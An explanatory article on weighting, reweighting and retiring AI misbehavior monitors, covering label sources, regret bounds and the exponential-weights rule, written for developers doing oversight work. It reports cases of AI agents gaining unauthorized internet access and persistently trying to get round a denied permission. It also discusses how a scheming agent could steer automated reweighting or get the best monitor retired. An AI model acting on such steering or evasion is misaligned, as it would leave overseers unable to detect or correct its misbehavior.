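# Automatically reweighting and retiring AI safety monitors based on observed performance

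## AI misbehavior monitors, ensembles and the labels that score them

An AI misbehavior monitor is a program or model that reads an AI agent's activity and scores how likely it is to be misbehavior. The monitored agent is typically a language model that writes code, runs commands and operates other software with little step-by-step supervision. AI developers increasingly rely on such agents for their own work, including safety research and model training. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes the concern that a misaligned agent, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, could use the access this work gives it for sabotage. A developer with several monitors has to decide how much weight to give each one. It can set the weights once by hand, or let an algorithm adjust them based on each monitor's past accuracy and remove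 the monitors that do badly.

Many monitors score each piece of activity, say from 0 to 1, and flag anything above a threshold the developer picks. A miss is misbehavior that the monitor doesn't flag, and a false alarm is acceptable activity that it does. Recall is the fraction of misbehavior that the monitor flags. When misbehavior is rare, most flags fall on acceptable activity even if the monitor is good. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 pieces of activity, 20 of them misbehavior, and a monitor flags 15 of those 20 along with 100 acceptable ones. Its recall is 75%, and it flags only about 1% of the acceptable activity, but only 13% of the 115 cases that reach a human reviewer are misbehavior. A lower threshold might raise recall to 90% (18 of 20) but also raise false alarms to 400, and then only about 4% of the flagged cases would be misbehavior.

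### Why developers combine monitors

Some monitors are general language models prompted to give a suspicion score. Others are guard models, which developers train specifically to classify exchanges as harmful or acceptable. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which is mainly about people misusing models, adds that monitors differ in whether they return a score or a yes or no, which model runs them, and whether they use a single call or a pipeline of several. It also cites a 2026 result by Harsh and colleagues that recall varied widely across fourteen openly available guard models and was unrelated to their size. Developers therefore have to test monitors rather than choose them by size. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other models for misbehavior, found that these monitors were much less reliable than realistic deployment would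 require. It also cites earlier evidence that the verdict depends strongly on which model does the monitoring.

Disagreement of this kind makes it harder to choose a single monitor, but it can help a developer who runs several. If two monitors each have a recall of 70% and their misses are independent, both miss the same misbehavior 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so a developer who acts on a flag from either one gets a recall of 91%. The false alarm rate also rises, from 1% for each monitor to 1.99% for the pair if their false alarms are independent. The recall figure is optimistic because two monitors built on similar models may well miss the same things. If their misses coincide exactly, the second adds nothing to recall.

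Some evidence from practice suggests that different kinds of monitors catch different problems. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified. This was misuse by customers rather than misbehavior by an agent, but the same reason for wanting more than one detector applies.

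A set of monitors whose scores feed into one decision is an ensemble. The most common way to combine them in the theory of learning algorithms is a weighted vote. Each monitor *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, its share of influence on the decision, and the weights sum to 1. If monitor *i* gives the activity a score *sᵢ*, the ensemble's score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and the ensemble flags the activity when S reaches a threshold. Take three monitors with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let their scores for one action be 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The ensemble's score is 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.16 = 0.53, which a threshold of 0.5 turns into a flag. Now move the weights to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The same three scores give 0.14 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.40, and the action passes. No monitor has changed its opinion of anything. For monitors that answer only yes or no, the scores are 1 and 0, and S is simply the total weight of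 the monitors that flagged. The sum makes sense only if the scores are on a comparable scale, so that 0.8 from one monitor means roughly what it means from another.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

The best-documented deployment is at OpenAI, which monitors the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026) reported the company's figures. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full conversation history, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of a session ending. It gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level, then passed it to people for review.

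In five months the system covered tens of millions of trajectories, each the record of one agent's run at a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own red-teaming (tests in which staff play the attacker). No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. If each conversation counts as one trajectory, fewer than one in 10,000 triggered a moderate alert.

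Less than 0.1% of traffic lay outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in bespoke or local setups. That could still mean up to 10,000 trajectories in every ten million, several times the number of moderate alerts. In *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, Constantin (2026) reports a less favourable outside estimate from the summer. Evaluators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research put the share eligible for monitoring at 99.2% for internal Codex agents and at 75% to 94% for agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models.

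The empty top category could mean that no scheming occurred or that the monitor missed it. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. With tens of millions of trajectories, people can read only a small fraction of what the agents do, so how that fraction is selected largely determines what anyone learns about the monitors.

By October 2026, OpenAI was describing a system closer to an ensemble. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by human response. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation.

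### Where labels come from

Measuring a monitor's accuracy requires knowing whether the activity it reviewed was actually misbehavior. A label is a later judgment of whether it was. Labels come from several sources, all of them incomplete.

The labels routinely come from human review. As GovAI describes the practice, reviewers examine the activity that monitors flag and judge whether it is concerning. This produces a steady record of false alarms and confirmed catches but almost no record of misses, because nobody reviews activity that no monitor flagged. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

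Staff reports are a useful check on monitors because they are made independently of them. According to Tarre, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found further cases. But employees report only what they notice, and misbehavior obvious enough for an engineer to spot is probably also the easiest kind for a monitor to detect. Flagging every reported case is therefore weak evidence of high recall on unreported misbehavior.

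Later incidents provide labels that are hard to dispute but can arrive very late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three of them, which Anthropic disclosed in July. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, about seven months later. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. The label "nothing else as severe happened" therefore depends on another automated detector and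 on a first pass that looked only for signs of internet access. Incidents also have to become known before they can provide labels. OpenAI is trying to make that more regular with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), which sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such cases and was accompanied by six reports from the preceding six months.

Auditors look for misbehavior without waiting for a flag or a complaint, and OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods. How much an audit adds depends on how the auditors choose their cases. In one experiment, Anthropic planted three saboteur models to see whether its pre-deployment audit would expose them. The automated auditing agent surfaced one on its own, and a human auditor supplied the signal for the other two by reading transcripts. The human read only a subset of the transcripts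 with the highest scores for concerning behavior, so the experiment doesn't show what an auditor would have found among those with low scores. Random audits are meant to fill that gap by picking activity by chance, whatever the monitors reported.

Whoever writes a test case knows the correct label, so tests are the only source on this list that measures misses directly and immediately. Their weakness is that they may differ from real deployment. OpenAI's monitor performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but the company noted that the test was in several respects easier for the monitor than real deployment.

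When human reviewers are too slow or too few, a stronger detector is sometimes used in their place. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another detector rather than recall, so they leave out any harm that both miss. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, is similarly cautious about the company's own tools, explaining where fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing each fall short.

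### Scoring, reweighting and retirement

Deployed classifiers drift, meaning that their accuracy changes as the activity they classify changes, so a developer cannot measure monitors once and leave their weights fixed. The activity changes when developers replace the monitored agent with a newer model or give it new tools and tasks. Monitoring can also alter the agent's behavior. In one case Tarre describes, an agent kept trying to get round a denied permission, and OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this. Rewriting them made such incidents rarer but did not end them, so the monitor was then classifying a different mix of activity from the one on which its performance had been measured. The monitor itself changes in self-assessment, where the model that held the conversation also judges it, so each new model brings a new monitor.

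*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) detects drift while a system runs. It builds on conformal test martingales, which work like a running bet that new data have stopped resembling the old. The stake starts at 1 and does not grow on average while nothing has changed, so an alarm set to sound at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the system runs. The method adapts to mild shifts in the mix of inputs and sounds an alarm for harmful ones. It also distinguishes whether the harm comes from inputs far outside anything seen before or from similar inputs that now deserve different labels. On real-world datasets it did better than existing methods. The paper covers AI deployments in general rather than misbehavior monitors, and its weights apply to data points. The method can alert a developer that old measurements no longer hold, but it does not choose which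 monitor to trust next.

A weighting rule is an algorithm that repeatedly updates the monitors' weights based on their observed performance. In each cycle, the monitors score a piece of activity, and the weighted vote flags or passes it. A label arrives later, perhaps after half an hour or perhaps after seven months. The rule compares each monitor's score with the label, assigns the monitor a loss (a number that represents the size of its error) and shifts weight from monitors with high losses to monitors with low ones. A monitor that keeps doing badly may be retired, meaning it no longer affects decisions. In the three-monitor example, retiring the second monitor and dividing its 0.3 between the other two in proportion to their weights leaves weights of about 0.71 and 0.29, and the ensemble's score for the same action drops from 0.53 to 0.37. Learning theorists judge such rules by their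 regret, which is the ensemble's total loss minus that of the best single monitor on the same recorded events.

The best monitor depends on how much weight the developer gives each type of error. Suppose a strict monitor makes 5 misses and 100 false alarms, while a lenient one makes 2 misses and 400 false alarms. If every error has a weight of 1, the strict monitor has the lower loss, 105 against 402. If a miss has a weight of 200 and a false alarm a weight of 1, the lenient monitor has the lower loss, 800 against 1,100. The two have equal losses when a miss is weighted exactly 100 times as heavily as a false alarm. No algorithm can supply that ratio, so people have to choose it. A rule that weights all errors equally will favor monitors that raise few alarms.

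No AI developer appears to have announced that it reweights or retires its monitors automatically. When OpenAI and Anthropic describe changes to their monitoring, they describe decisions by staff. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes improvements the company made to its monitoring systems in the month after it disclosed the first incidents. The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that no developer automates these decisions, since companies have no general duty to publish how they combine monitor scores, and some may already automate part of the process.

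Unlike fixed weights, automatically updated weights could be influenced by the monitored agent, because they would follow the monitors' record, and the agent's own behavior would make up much of that record. Steering is behavior by the monitored agent that changes which monitors gain or lose weight, to its later advantage. It would require an agent that can predict, at least roughly, how the reweighting rule responds and that has goals beyond its present task. The first condition is plausible for coding agents, some of which can inspect the documentation and code behind the safeguards around them. On the second, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had found no evidence of motives beyond the task at hand, but that finding itself depends on the monitors. It is an open question whether a capable agent could steer in practice and whether it would gain enough to make the effort worthwhile.

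## Regret and the weighting rules that keep it small

To define regret exactly, divide the record into T rounds. In each round the K monitors score one piece of activity, and a label follows: 1 for misbehavior, 0 for acceptable activity. A monitor's loss is the distance between its score and the label, so a score of 0.2 for real misbehavior costs 0.8. The ensemble's loss is the distance between its own score S and the label. Because S is a weighted average, this loss equals the weighted average of the monitors' losses. Write wₜᵢ for the weight of monitor i in round t and ℓₜᵢ for its loss. Then

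Regret = Σₜ Σᵢ wₜᵢ ℓₜᵢ − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜᵢ

Regret is the ensemble's total loss, H, minus the total loss of the single monitor that did best over the whole record, L*. If the ensemble's total loss is 130 and the best monitor's is 90, the regret is 40. Theorists look for weighting rules whose regret per round shrinks toward zero as the record grows, no matter how unfavorable the record is.

An ensemble's total loss can differ from its number of wrong decisions. The three-monitor ensemble described earlier scored 0.53 and flagged the activity. If the activity was misbehavior, the decision was right but the loss is still 0.47. With a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble decides wrongly only when its loss is at least 0.5, so the number of wrong decisions is at most twice its total loss. A developer can avoid the doubling by picking one monitor at random each round, with the weights as probabilities, and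 acting on its output. If the monitors output only yes or no, the expected number of wrong decisions is then exactly H.

### Why following the leader fails

The most obvious weighting rule, follow-the-leader, gives all the weight to the monitor with the lowest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a short sequence that defeats it. In round 1, monitor A has a loss of 0.5 and monitor B has none. After that, B is wrong in even rounds and A in odd ones. B has the lower total loss after round 1, so it gets all the weight in round 2, when it is wrong. A then has the lower total, 0.5 to B's 1, so it gets all the weight in round 3, when it is wrong.

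After 100 rounds, A has a total loss of 49.5 and B has 50, so each was right about half the time. Follow-the-leader has a total loss of 99.25. It loses 0.25 in the first round, when the two monitors share the weight, and 1 in every later round, because it follows the monitor that is wrong in that round. Its regret is 49.75, or almost half a unit per round, and this rate does not fall as the record gets longer.

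Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that every deterministic rule for picking one option has a per-round regret of at least one half in the worst case. The proof assumes an opponent who knows the rule and can therefore work out which option it will pick next. Each round, the opponent makes that option fail and all the others succeed. The rule then fails every round, although always picking the same option would have succeeded at least half the time for some option.

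Thresholded votes have the same weakness. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) consider two forecasters, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. Any deterministic rule for combining their answers can be wrong in every round, even though one of the two forecasters is wrong in at most half the rounds. The guarantees below therefore apply to the weighted loss or to random draws, and a developer who thresholds the score must accept the factor of two.

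Follow-the-leader often does very well on ordinary data. De Rooij and colleagues show that its regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. If errors are independent from round to round and one monitor really is better, the lead almost surely changes only a finite number of times. Follow-the-leader does poorly when two monitors have similar overall performance and their errors follow a pattern. For example, one monitor may be better at reading code changes and the other at reading shell commands, while the agent keeps switching between the two kinds of work.

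### The exponential-weights rule

Exponential weights avoids the trap by moving weight gradually. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, introduced it under the name Hedge, as a generalization of Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted-majority rule. Other authors call it multiplicative weights. Freund and Schapire describe a gambler who splits each race's stake among his friends according to how well they have been doing. He hopes to finish the season nearly as rich as if he had backed the luckiest friend throughout. For monitors the rule has five steps:

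1. Give each of the K monitors a weight of 1/K.
2. Combine the scores using the current weights, and decide whether to flag.
3. When the label arrives, compute each monitor's loss.
4. Multiply each monitor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate.
5. Divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to 1 again, and return to step 2.

The table shows three yes-or-no monitors over four rounds with η = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. At that rate, each error halves a monitor's weight before the division in step 5.

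| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Monitors in error | Ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | B | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | B and C | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | A | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | C | 0.400 |
| After round 4 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | | Total 1.905 |

A made one error, and B and C made two each, so the regret is 1.905 − 1 = 0.905. B and C end with equal weights even though B's errors came earlier, because the weights depend only on total loss. Old errors therefore count as much as recent ones. No weight reaches zero, so a monitor that improves can regain influence, which retirement would prevent.

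The learning rate η sets how strongly the weights respond to observed performance. At η = 0, the weights never change. As η grows without limit, the rule becomes follow-the-leader, with all the problems described above.

### How large the regret can get

The proof that regret stays small is a few lines long and tracks one number, W, the sum of the monitors' unnormalized weights. A monitor with total loss Lᵢ contributes e^(−ηLᵢ), so W starts at K and falls as errors accumulate. In the table it falls from 3 to 2.5, 1.75, 1.25 and 1.

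W cannot fall too far, because the best monitor's own contribution is part of it. After T rounds, W is at least e^(−ηL*). But W must fall whenever the ensemble does badly, since a high ensemble loss means that the monitors holding most of the weight were wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about bounded random quantities, makes this precise: in a round where the ensemble's loss is h, W shrinks to at most e^(−ηh + η²/8) times its previous value. Over T rounds the two facts combine into

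e^(−ηL*) ≤ W ≤ K × e^(−ηH + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

H − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the price of starting with no idea which monitor is best, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the price of reacting to noise, and a higher learning rate raises it. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln K / T), where the bound becomes

Regret ≤ √((T/2) ln K)

With ten monitors and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.043 and the regret bound is √(5,000 × 2.303), or about 107, which is roughly one unit of loss per hundred rounds. Each full error cuts a monitor's weight by about 4% relative to a monitor that was right. With 100 monitors instead of ten, the bound would rise only to 152. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound per round halves.

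Versions of this bound in the literature differ by constant factors. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first gives an easier proof of √(2T ln K), which is 215 in this example, and Hartline's form comes to about 303. The learning rate above depends on T, which a developer running a monitoring system indefinitely doesn't know. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) solves this with a learning rate that decreases each round. This guarantees regret of at most √(T ln K) for every T at once, or 152 here.

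No rule can do much better in the worst case. Suppose that every label is a coin flip and every monitor guesses at random. Any weighting rule then has an expected loss of T/2, but for large T and K, the luckiest of the K monitors has a total loss about √((T/2) ln K) lower, which matches the upper bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this match in the limit, and Orabona (2015) proves a version for finite T and K in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*. For ten monitors and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest monitor's loss is about 77 below the average, so the best possible guarantee is between 77 and 107.

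Freund and Schapire assume nothing about where the losses come from, so an adversary may choose them even after seeing the weights. The proof does assume that each round's correct label arrives before the next round begins, which the human review described earlier doesn't guarantee. The proof also takes the recorded events as given, so it doesn't cover how an agent would have behaved under different weights.

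### The guarantee when misbehavior is rare

When misbehavior is rare, a developer can't tell from a regret bound of 107 over 10,000 rounds whether an ensemble catches it. Suppose five of those rounds contain misbehavior. An ensemble that misses all five and raises no false alarms has a total loss of 5. Even if one of its monitors was perfect, its regret is 5, which is well within the bound.

The weights can also shift toward a less useful monitor. Suppose one of the ten monitors never flags anything, while another catches all five cases but raises false alarms on 1% of the remaining activity. If each error adds 1 to a monitor's loss, the silent monitor has a loss of 5 and the useful one a loss of about 100. At a learning rate of 0.043, the useful monitor ends up with less than 2% of the silent monitor's weight.

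Assigning a larger loss to a miss, say 1,000 against 1 for a false alarm, reverses this ranking, as it did for the strict and lenient monitors earlier, but the guarantee stays as weak as before. The proof needs losses between 0 and 1, so the developer has to divide them all by 1,000 before applying the rule. In the original units, the bound then grows to about 107,000, while missing all five cases gives a loss of 5,000. The bound equals the loss from about 107 misses, whatever loss is assigned to each miss. The weights also barely respond, and after 10,000 rounds the silent monitor still has 81% of the useful one's weight.

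A different bound offers a partial way out. The general one is the same whether the best monitor was excellent or useless, but Freund and Schapire also prove that, with a suitable learning rate,

H ≤ L* + √(2 L* ln K) + ln K

If the best of ten monitors has a total loss of 2, the ensemble's total loss is at most 2 + 3.03 + 2.30, or about 7.3, however many rounds there are. Its regret is therefore at most 5.3 instead of 107. A learning rate of about 0.92 achieves this bound, and at that rate each full error cuts a monitor's weight by 60%.

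Whether this is enough depends on what goes into L*. The table applies the small-loss bound to ten monitors and counts losses in units of one miss.

| Best monitor's record | L* | Limit on the ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No errors at all | 0 | 2.3 |
| One miss | 1 | 5.4 |
| Two misses | 2 | 7.3 |
| No misses, 100 false alarms, equal charges | 100 | 124 |
| No misses, 100 false alarms, a miss charged 1,000 times as much | 0.1 | 3.1 |

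With only five cases of misbehavior, a limit above 5 rules nothing out, and a single miss by the best monitor pushes the limit past 5. False alarms also count in L*, so at equal charges a monitor with perfect recall and a 1% false alarm rate gives a limit of 124. The heavier charge helps only in the last row, where it shrinks the 100 false alarms to a tenth of a miss. The limit there is 3.1, which means the ensemble should catch at least about two of the five cases on average. The remaining 2.3 is mostly unavoidable. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi note that the limit must include a term proportional to the largest possible loss and to the logarithm of K. This is because only real misbehavior reveals which monitors miss it, so the ensemble gets some cases wrong before the record can separate good monitors from bad.

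That last row has two further drawbacks. Its learning rate is so high that one miss cuts a monitor's weight by 87%, and one wrong label would do the same to a good monitor. The developer also needs a decent estimate of L* before the record exists. AdaHedge, a rule by de Rooij and colleagues that tunes its own learning rate, doesn't need that estimate, but its guarantee is looser. In the last row's setting, it limits the ensemble's loss to about 15 misses, and all five again fall within that limit.

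Some researchers avoid adding the two kinds of error together. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) discusses maximizing recall subject to a cap on the false alarm rate. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many false alarms a miss is worth, but the regret bounds for such constrained problems grow faster with T. One of the paper's algorithms never breaks its constraint and has regret of order T^(3/4), which is 1,000 at T = 10,000 before constants, compared with 100 for √T. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) used Hedge to weight several verifiers, which accept or reject a language model's answers, and bounded false accepts and false rejects separately. Each bound averages over one kind of case, so thousands of easy cases cannot hide a high miss rate, though five cases would still be too few for a tight bound.

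### When the best monitor is poor

Regret measures how much worse the ensemble does than the best single monitor, which may itself be bad. If all ten monitors miss the same five cases, the ensemble can miss them too and still have zero regret. No weighting rule can fix this, because a weighted average of scores never exceeds the highest score. If every monitor scores an action below the threshold, so does the ensemble.

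Detectors in neighboring fields often fail together in this way. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, trained five standard classifiers to detect network intrusions and card fraud, giving each a different 60% of the features. Their probability estimates still correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. In a separate simulated test with twelve classes of traffic, Wang compared five ways of combining detectors. All five had a recall of zero on the two rarest attacks, each of which made up less than 0.01% of the samples. Nobody appears to have published equivalent figures for misbehavior monitors built on similar language models.

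The most accurate monitor may not be the most valuable one. Wang's method weights each detector by how much worse the ensemble would do without it, rather than by its own errors. In a smaller test on intrusion data, Wang combined four classifiers with one language model prompted in four ways. The prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning was the second weakest of the eight detectors on its own, yet it received the largest weight, 0.40, because its errors differed from the others'. The ensemble missed 29.6% of attacks, against 34.5% for the most accurate single detector, but its false alarm rate was about 11 percentage points higher. Exponential weights would have lowered that prompt's weight, because it penalizes each monitor for its own errors.

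Regret can be measured against an even weaker benchmark. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) reports that its screening system's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, but it measures regret against the label that each language model in the chain would give most often if asked many times. A model that consistently calls a dangerous message safe has no regret by this measure. Consistent with this, sampling the models repeatedly cut the false alarm rate from 0.159 to 0.095 on one dataset but left the miss rate about the same as under simpler methods. A developer therefore needs to know what the comparison was to interpret "low regret" in a description of a monitoring system.

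Even an accurate benchmark can be out of date, because L* is the loss of one monitor over the whole record. If one monitor is best until the developer upgrades the agent and another is best afterwards, a rule can match the overall loss of the better one and still give the wrong monitor the most weight for months. Recent data should then get more weight than old data. Wang found that recomputing the weights on a sliding window cut the miss rate from 15.2% to 11.9% after a sudden change and from 16.0% to 12.7% when changes recurred. It made no useful difference when change was gradual (5.9% with fixed weights, 6.1% with the window).

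### A reported check of the √T bound

Wang's paper also reports an experimental check of the regret bound, which it states as 2√(T ln K), one of the looser forms. It gives regret at three record lengths but doesn't give the number of detectors with these results, so the last column below shows the bound for five, the number in Wang's main experiments.

| Rounds | Regret | Regret per round | Regret ÷ √T | Bound for K = 5 |
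|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 | 0.074 | 0.74 | 25.4 |
| 500 | 36.4 | 0.073 | 1.63 | 56.7 |
| 1,000 | 80.8 | 0.081 | 2.56 | 80.2 |

Wang interprets the fall in regret per round from 0.074 to 0.073 as confirmation that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But regret per round is higher at 1,000 rounds than at the start, which contradicts this. Over the whole range, the number of rounds grows tenfold and total regret grows almost elevenfold. If total regret had grown in proportion to √T, it would have risen from 7.4 to about 23. The rule was therefore not approaching the performance of the best fixed weighting in this experiment.

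This doesn't refute the theorem, because an upper bound allows regret to grow linearly for a while as long as it stays below the bound, and the first two figures are well below it. How regret grows also can't be determined from three numbers with no measure of spread. But if there were five detectors, the last figure, 80.8, slightly exceeds the bound, which is supposed to hold for every possible sequence.

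The most likely explanation is a mismatch between the proof and the program. Wang's proof covers the standard rule, which penalizes each detector for its own loss. The algorithm Wang describes updates the weights by each detector's contribution to the ensemble, and the standard proof doesn't automatically apply to that update. A longer run would help distinguish the explanations. At 10,000 rounds, the bound for five detectors is about 254, while regret growing at the observed rate would reach around 800.

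## Retiring a monitor, testing it first and bringing it back

The exponential weights algorithm shrinks a poor monitor's weight but never sets it to zero, so the developer keeps paying to run a monitor that barely affects any decision. Using a language model to read all of an agent's activity is expensive, and most developers will eventually want to stop. The loss depends on what they switch off.

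### Four ways to reduce a monitor's influence

| Act | Still scores activity? | Still affects decisions? | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the weight | Yes | A little | Some flags that depended on this monitor |
| Shadow running | Yes | No | All such flags, and the reviews they would have led to |
| Muting | No | No | Also its scores on current activity |
| Deletion | No | No | Also any chance to rescore old activity or bring it back |

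Shadow running, muting and deletion are all forms of retirement. Shadow running keeps a complete record of scores but not of labels, because probably nobody will review activity that only the shadow monitor found suspicious. Muting means the developer stops running the monitor but keeps its files. The developer can often fill the gap in scores later by running the monitor over stored transcripts, but for an activation probe this works only if someone also stored the model's internal states. Only deletion is final. If an incident comes to light seven months late, nobody can find out whether a deleted monitor would have caught it.

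Muting also matters for monitors that keep learning from new labels. *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) distinguishes two ways to pause a learning predictor. A frozen predictor resumes exactly where it stopped, which suits a program that predicts the images of a television show interrupted by a commercial break. A sleeping predictor misses whatever happens while it is paused, as when the viewer switches to another channel and back while the show continues. A muted monitor is usually like the sleeping predictor, because the agent and its tasks change while it is muted.

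Continuing to train a monitor while it is retired can make it worse. For example, a predictor might estimate the share of ones in a sequence as (ones + 1)/(observations + 2). After ten ones, its estimate is 11/12, or 0.92. If it is then trained on ten zeros, the estimate falls to 11/22, or 0.50. When the ones return, a predictor that was not trained on the zeros starts from 0.92 and predicts them much better. A developer who plans to bring a monitor back for the kind of work it used to handle well may therefore want to keep a copy from that time.

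### The dying-experts model

Ordinary regret compares the ensemble with the best single monitor over the whole record, which makes little sense if that monitor was unavailable for half of it. *Dying Experts* (Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta, 2019) uses the best ordering as its benchmark when predictors ("experts") disappear one after another and never return. An ordering ranks all K experts, and following it means always using the highest-ranked one still available. Ranking regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from following the best ordering.

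If m rounds end with a removal and the learner isn't given the order of removals, the best achievable regret is of order √(mT ln K). A simple algorithm, Resetting-Hedge, achieves this by running exponential weights and resetting them to equal after every removal. With ten monitors, 10,000 rounds and four evenly spaced removals, each of the five stretches has 2,000 rounds and a regret bound of √(1,000 × 2.303), or 48. The total regret is therefore at most 240, compared with a bound of 107 without removals.

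A learner given the order of removals in advance can do better, because many orderings then behave identically. For example, if monitor 1 will disappear first, ranking it anywhere but at the top makes no difference. With one removal at a time, only 2^m × (K − m) distinct orderings remain, which is 96 here. Exponential weights over those 96 has a regret bound of √(5,000 × ln 96), or 151. In general, the bound is of order √(T(m + ln K)). The saving is at most a logarithmic factor. Shayestehmanesh and colleagues find this a little surprising, given how much information the learner has.

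Resetting also discards everything learned about the survivors. The paper's alternative gives the same weights as running exponential weights over all K! orderings, but it stores only a couple of numbers per expert. When an expert dies, the algorithm splits its weight equally among the survivors. A refined version has a regret bound that depends on how often the best ordering has to switch experts, which can be far less often than experts die. Losing experts that the best ordering never used doesn't increase the bound.

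The model fits monitors imperfectly because it covers removals with outside causes. The paper's examples are laws that ban discriminatory predictors and advertising contracts that expire. A developer who retires monitors for poor scores causes the removals, and ranking regret then leaves out the most important mistake. Suppose monitor A makes 5 errors in the first 100 rounds and monitor B makes 2, so the developer retires A. Over the next 9,900 rounds, A would have made no errors, while B is wrong 5% of the time. B ends with a loss of 497, while A would have ended with 5. Once A is gone, every ordering follows B, so the ensemble's ranking regret stops growing after round 100 and does not include the loss caused by retiring A.

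The proof that no algorithm can beat √(mT ln K) relies on repeatedly removing the best expert. In each stretch, one expert does best and all the others tie. The best one is then removed, so what the learner has learned is useless in the next stretch. Score-based retirement should rarely remove the best monitor if the scores are reliable, but an agent that could manipulate the scores would have a reason to get that monitor retired.

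In the older sleeping-experts problem, experts can return after being unavailable. If an adversary chooses both the losses and which experts are available, there is probably no efficient algorithm with low ranking regret. Researchers therefore often use per-action regret, one of the two measures that *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) distinguishes. It compares the learner with each expert only over the rounds in which that expert was available, or "awake". The standard algorithm leaves a sleeping expert's weight unchanged and divides the remaining weight among the awake experts. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies this approach to weather forecasts, with a regret bound that depends on how the forecaster wakes the experts.

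### When scores decide who goes

Research on bandit problems, in which a learner sees the result only of the option it picked, shows how fragile score-based removal can be. In one standard method, the learner tries all options in rotation and permanently drops an option once its average is clearly below another's. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an adversary can make this method drop the best option, with no chance of recovery, by falsifying only the earliest results. The number of results the adversary must falsify grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it less than doubles between ten thousand rounds and ten million.

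*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents an algorithm that avoids this by never dropping an option permanently. The algorithm works in periods, each roughly four times as long as the last. It tries seemingly poor options less often but still tries them in every period, and it sets the frequencies using only the previous period's results. Falsified results therefore add regret of at most the order of the number of options times the total amount of falsification. A muted monitor is like an option the learner no longer tries. Shadow running removes much of the problem, at least where labels exist, because the developer can keep comparing the retired monitor with the active ones.

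*Dynamic Weighted Majority* (Kolter and Maloof, 2007) describes an early algorithm that both removes and replaces ensemble members. It halves a member's weight after each error, rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and removes any member whose weight is below 0.01. Seven halvings reduce a weight from 1 to 0.008, so the algorithm removes a member once it has made about seven more errors than the member with the largest weight. When the ensemble gets an example wrong, the algorithm adds a new, untrained member with a weight of 1. All members then learn from the example.

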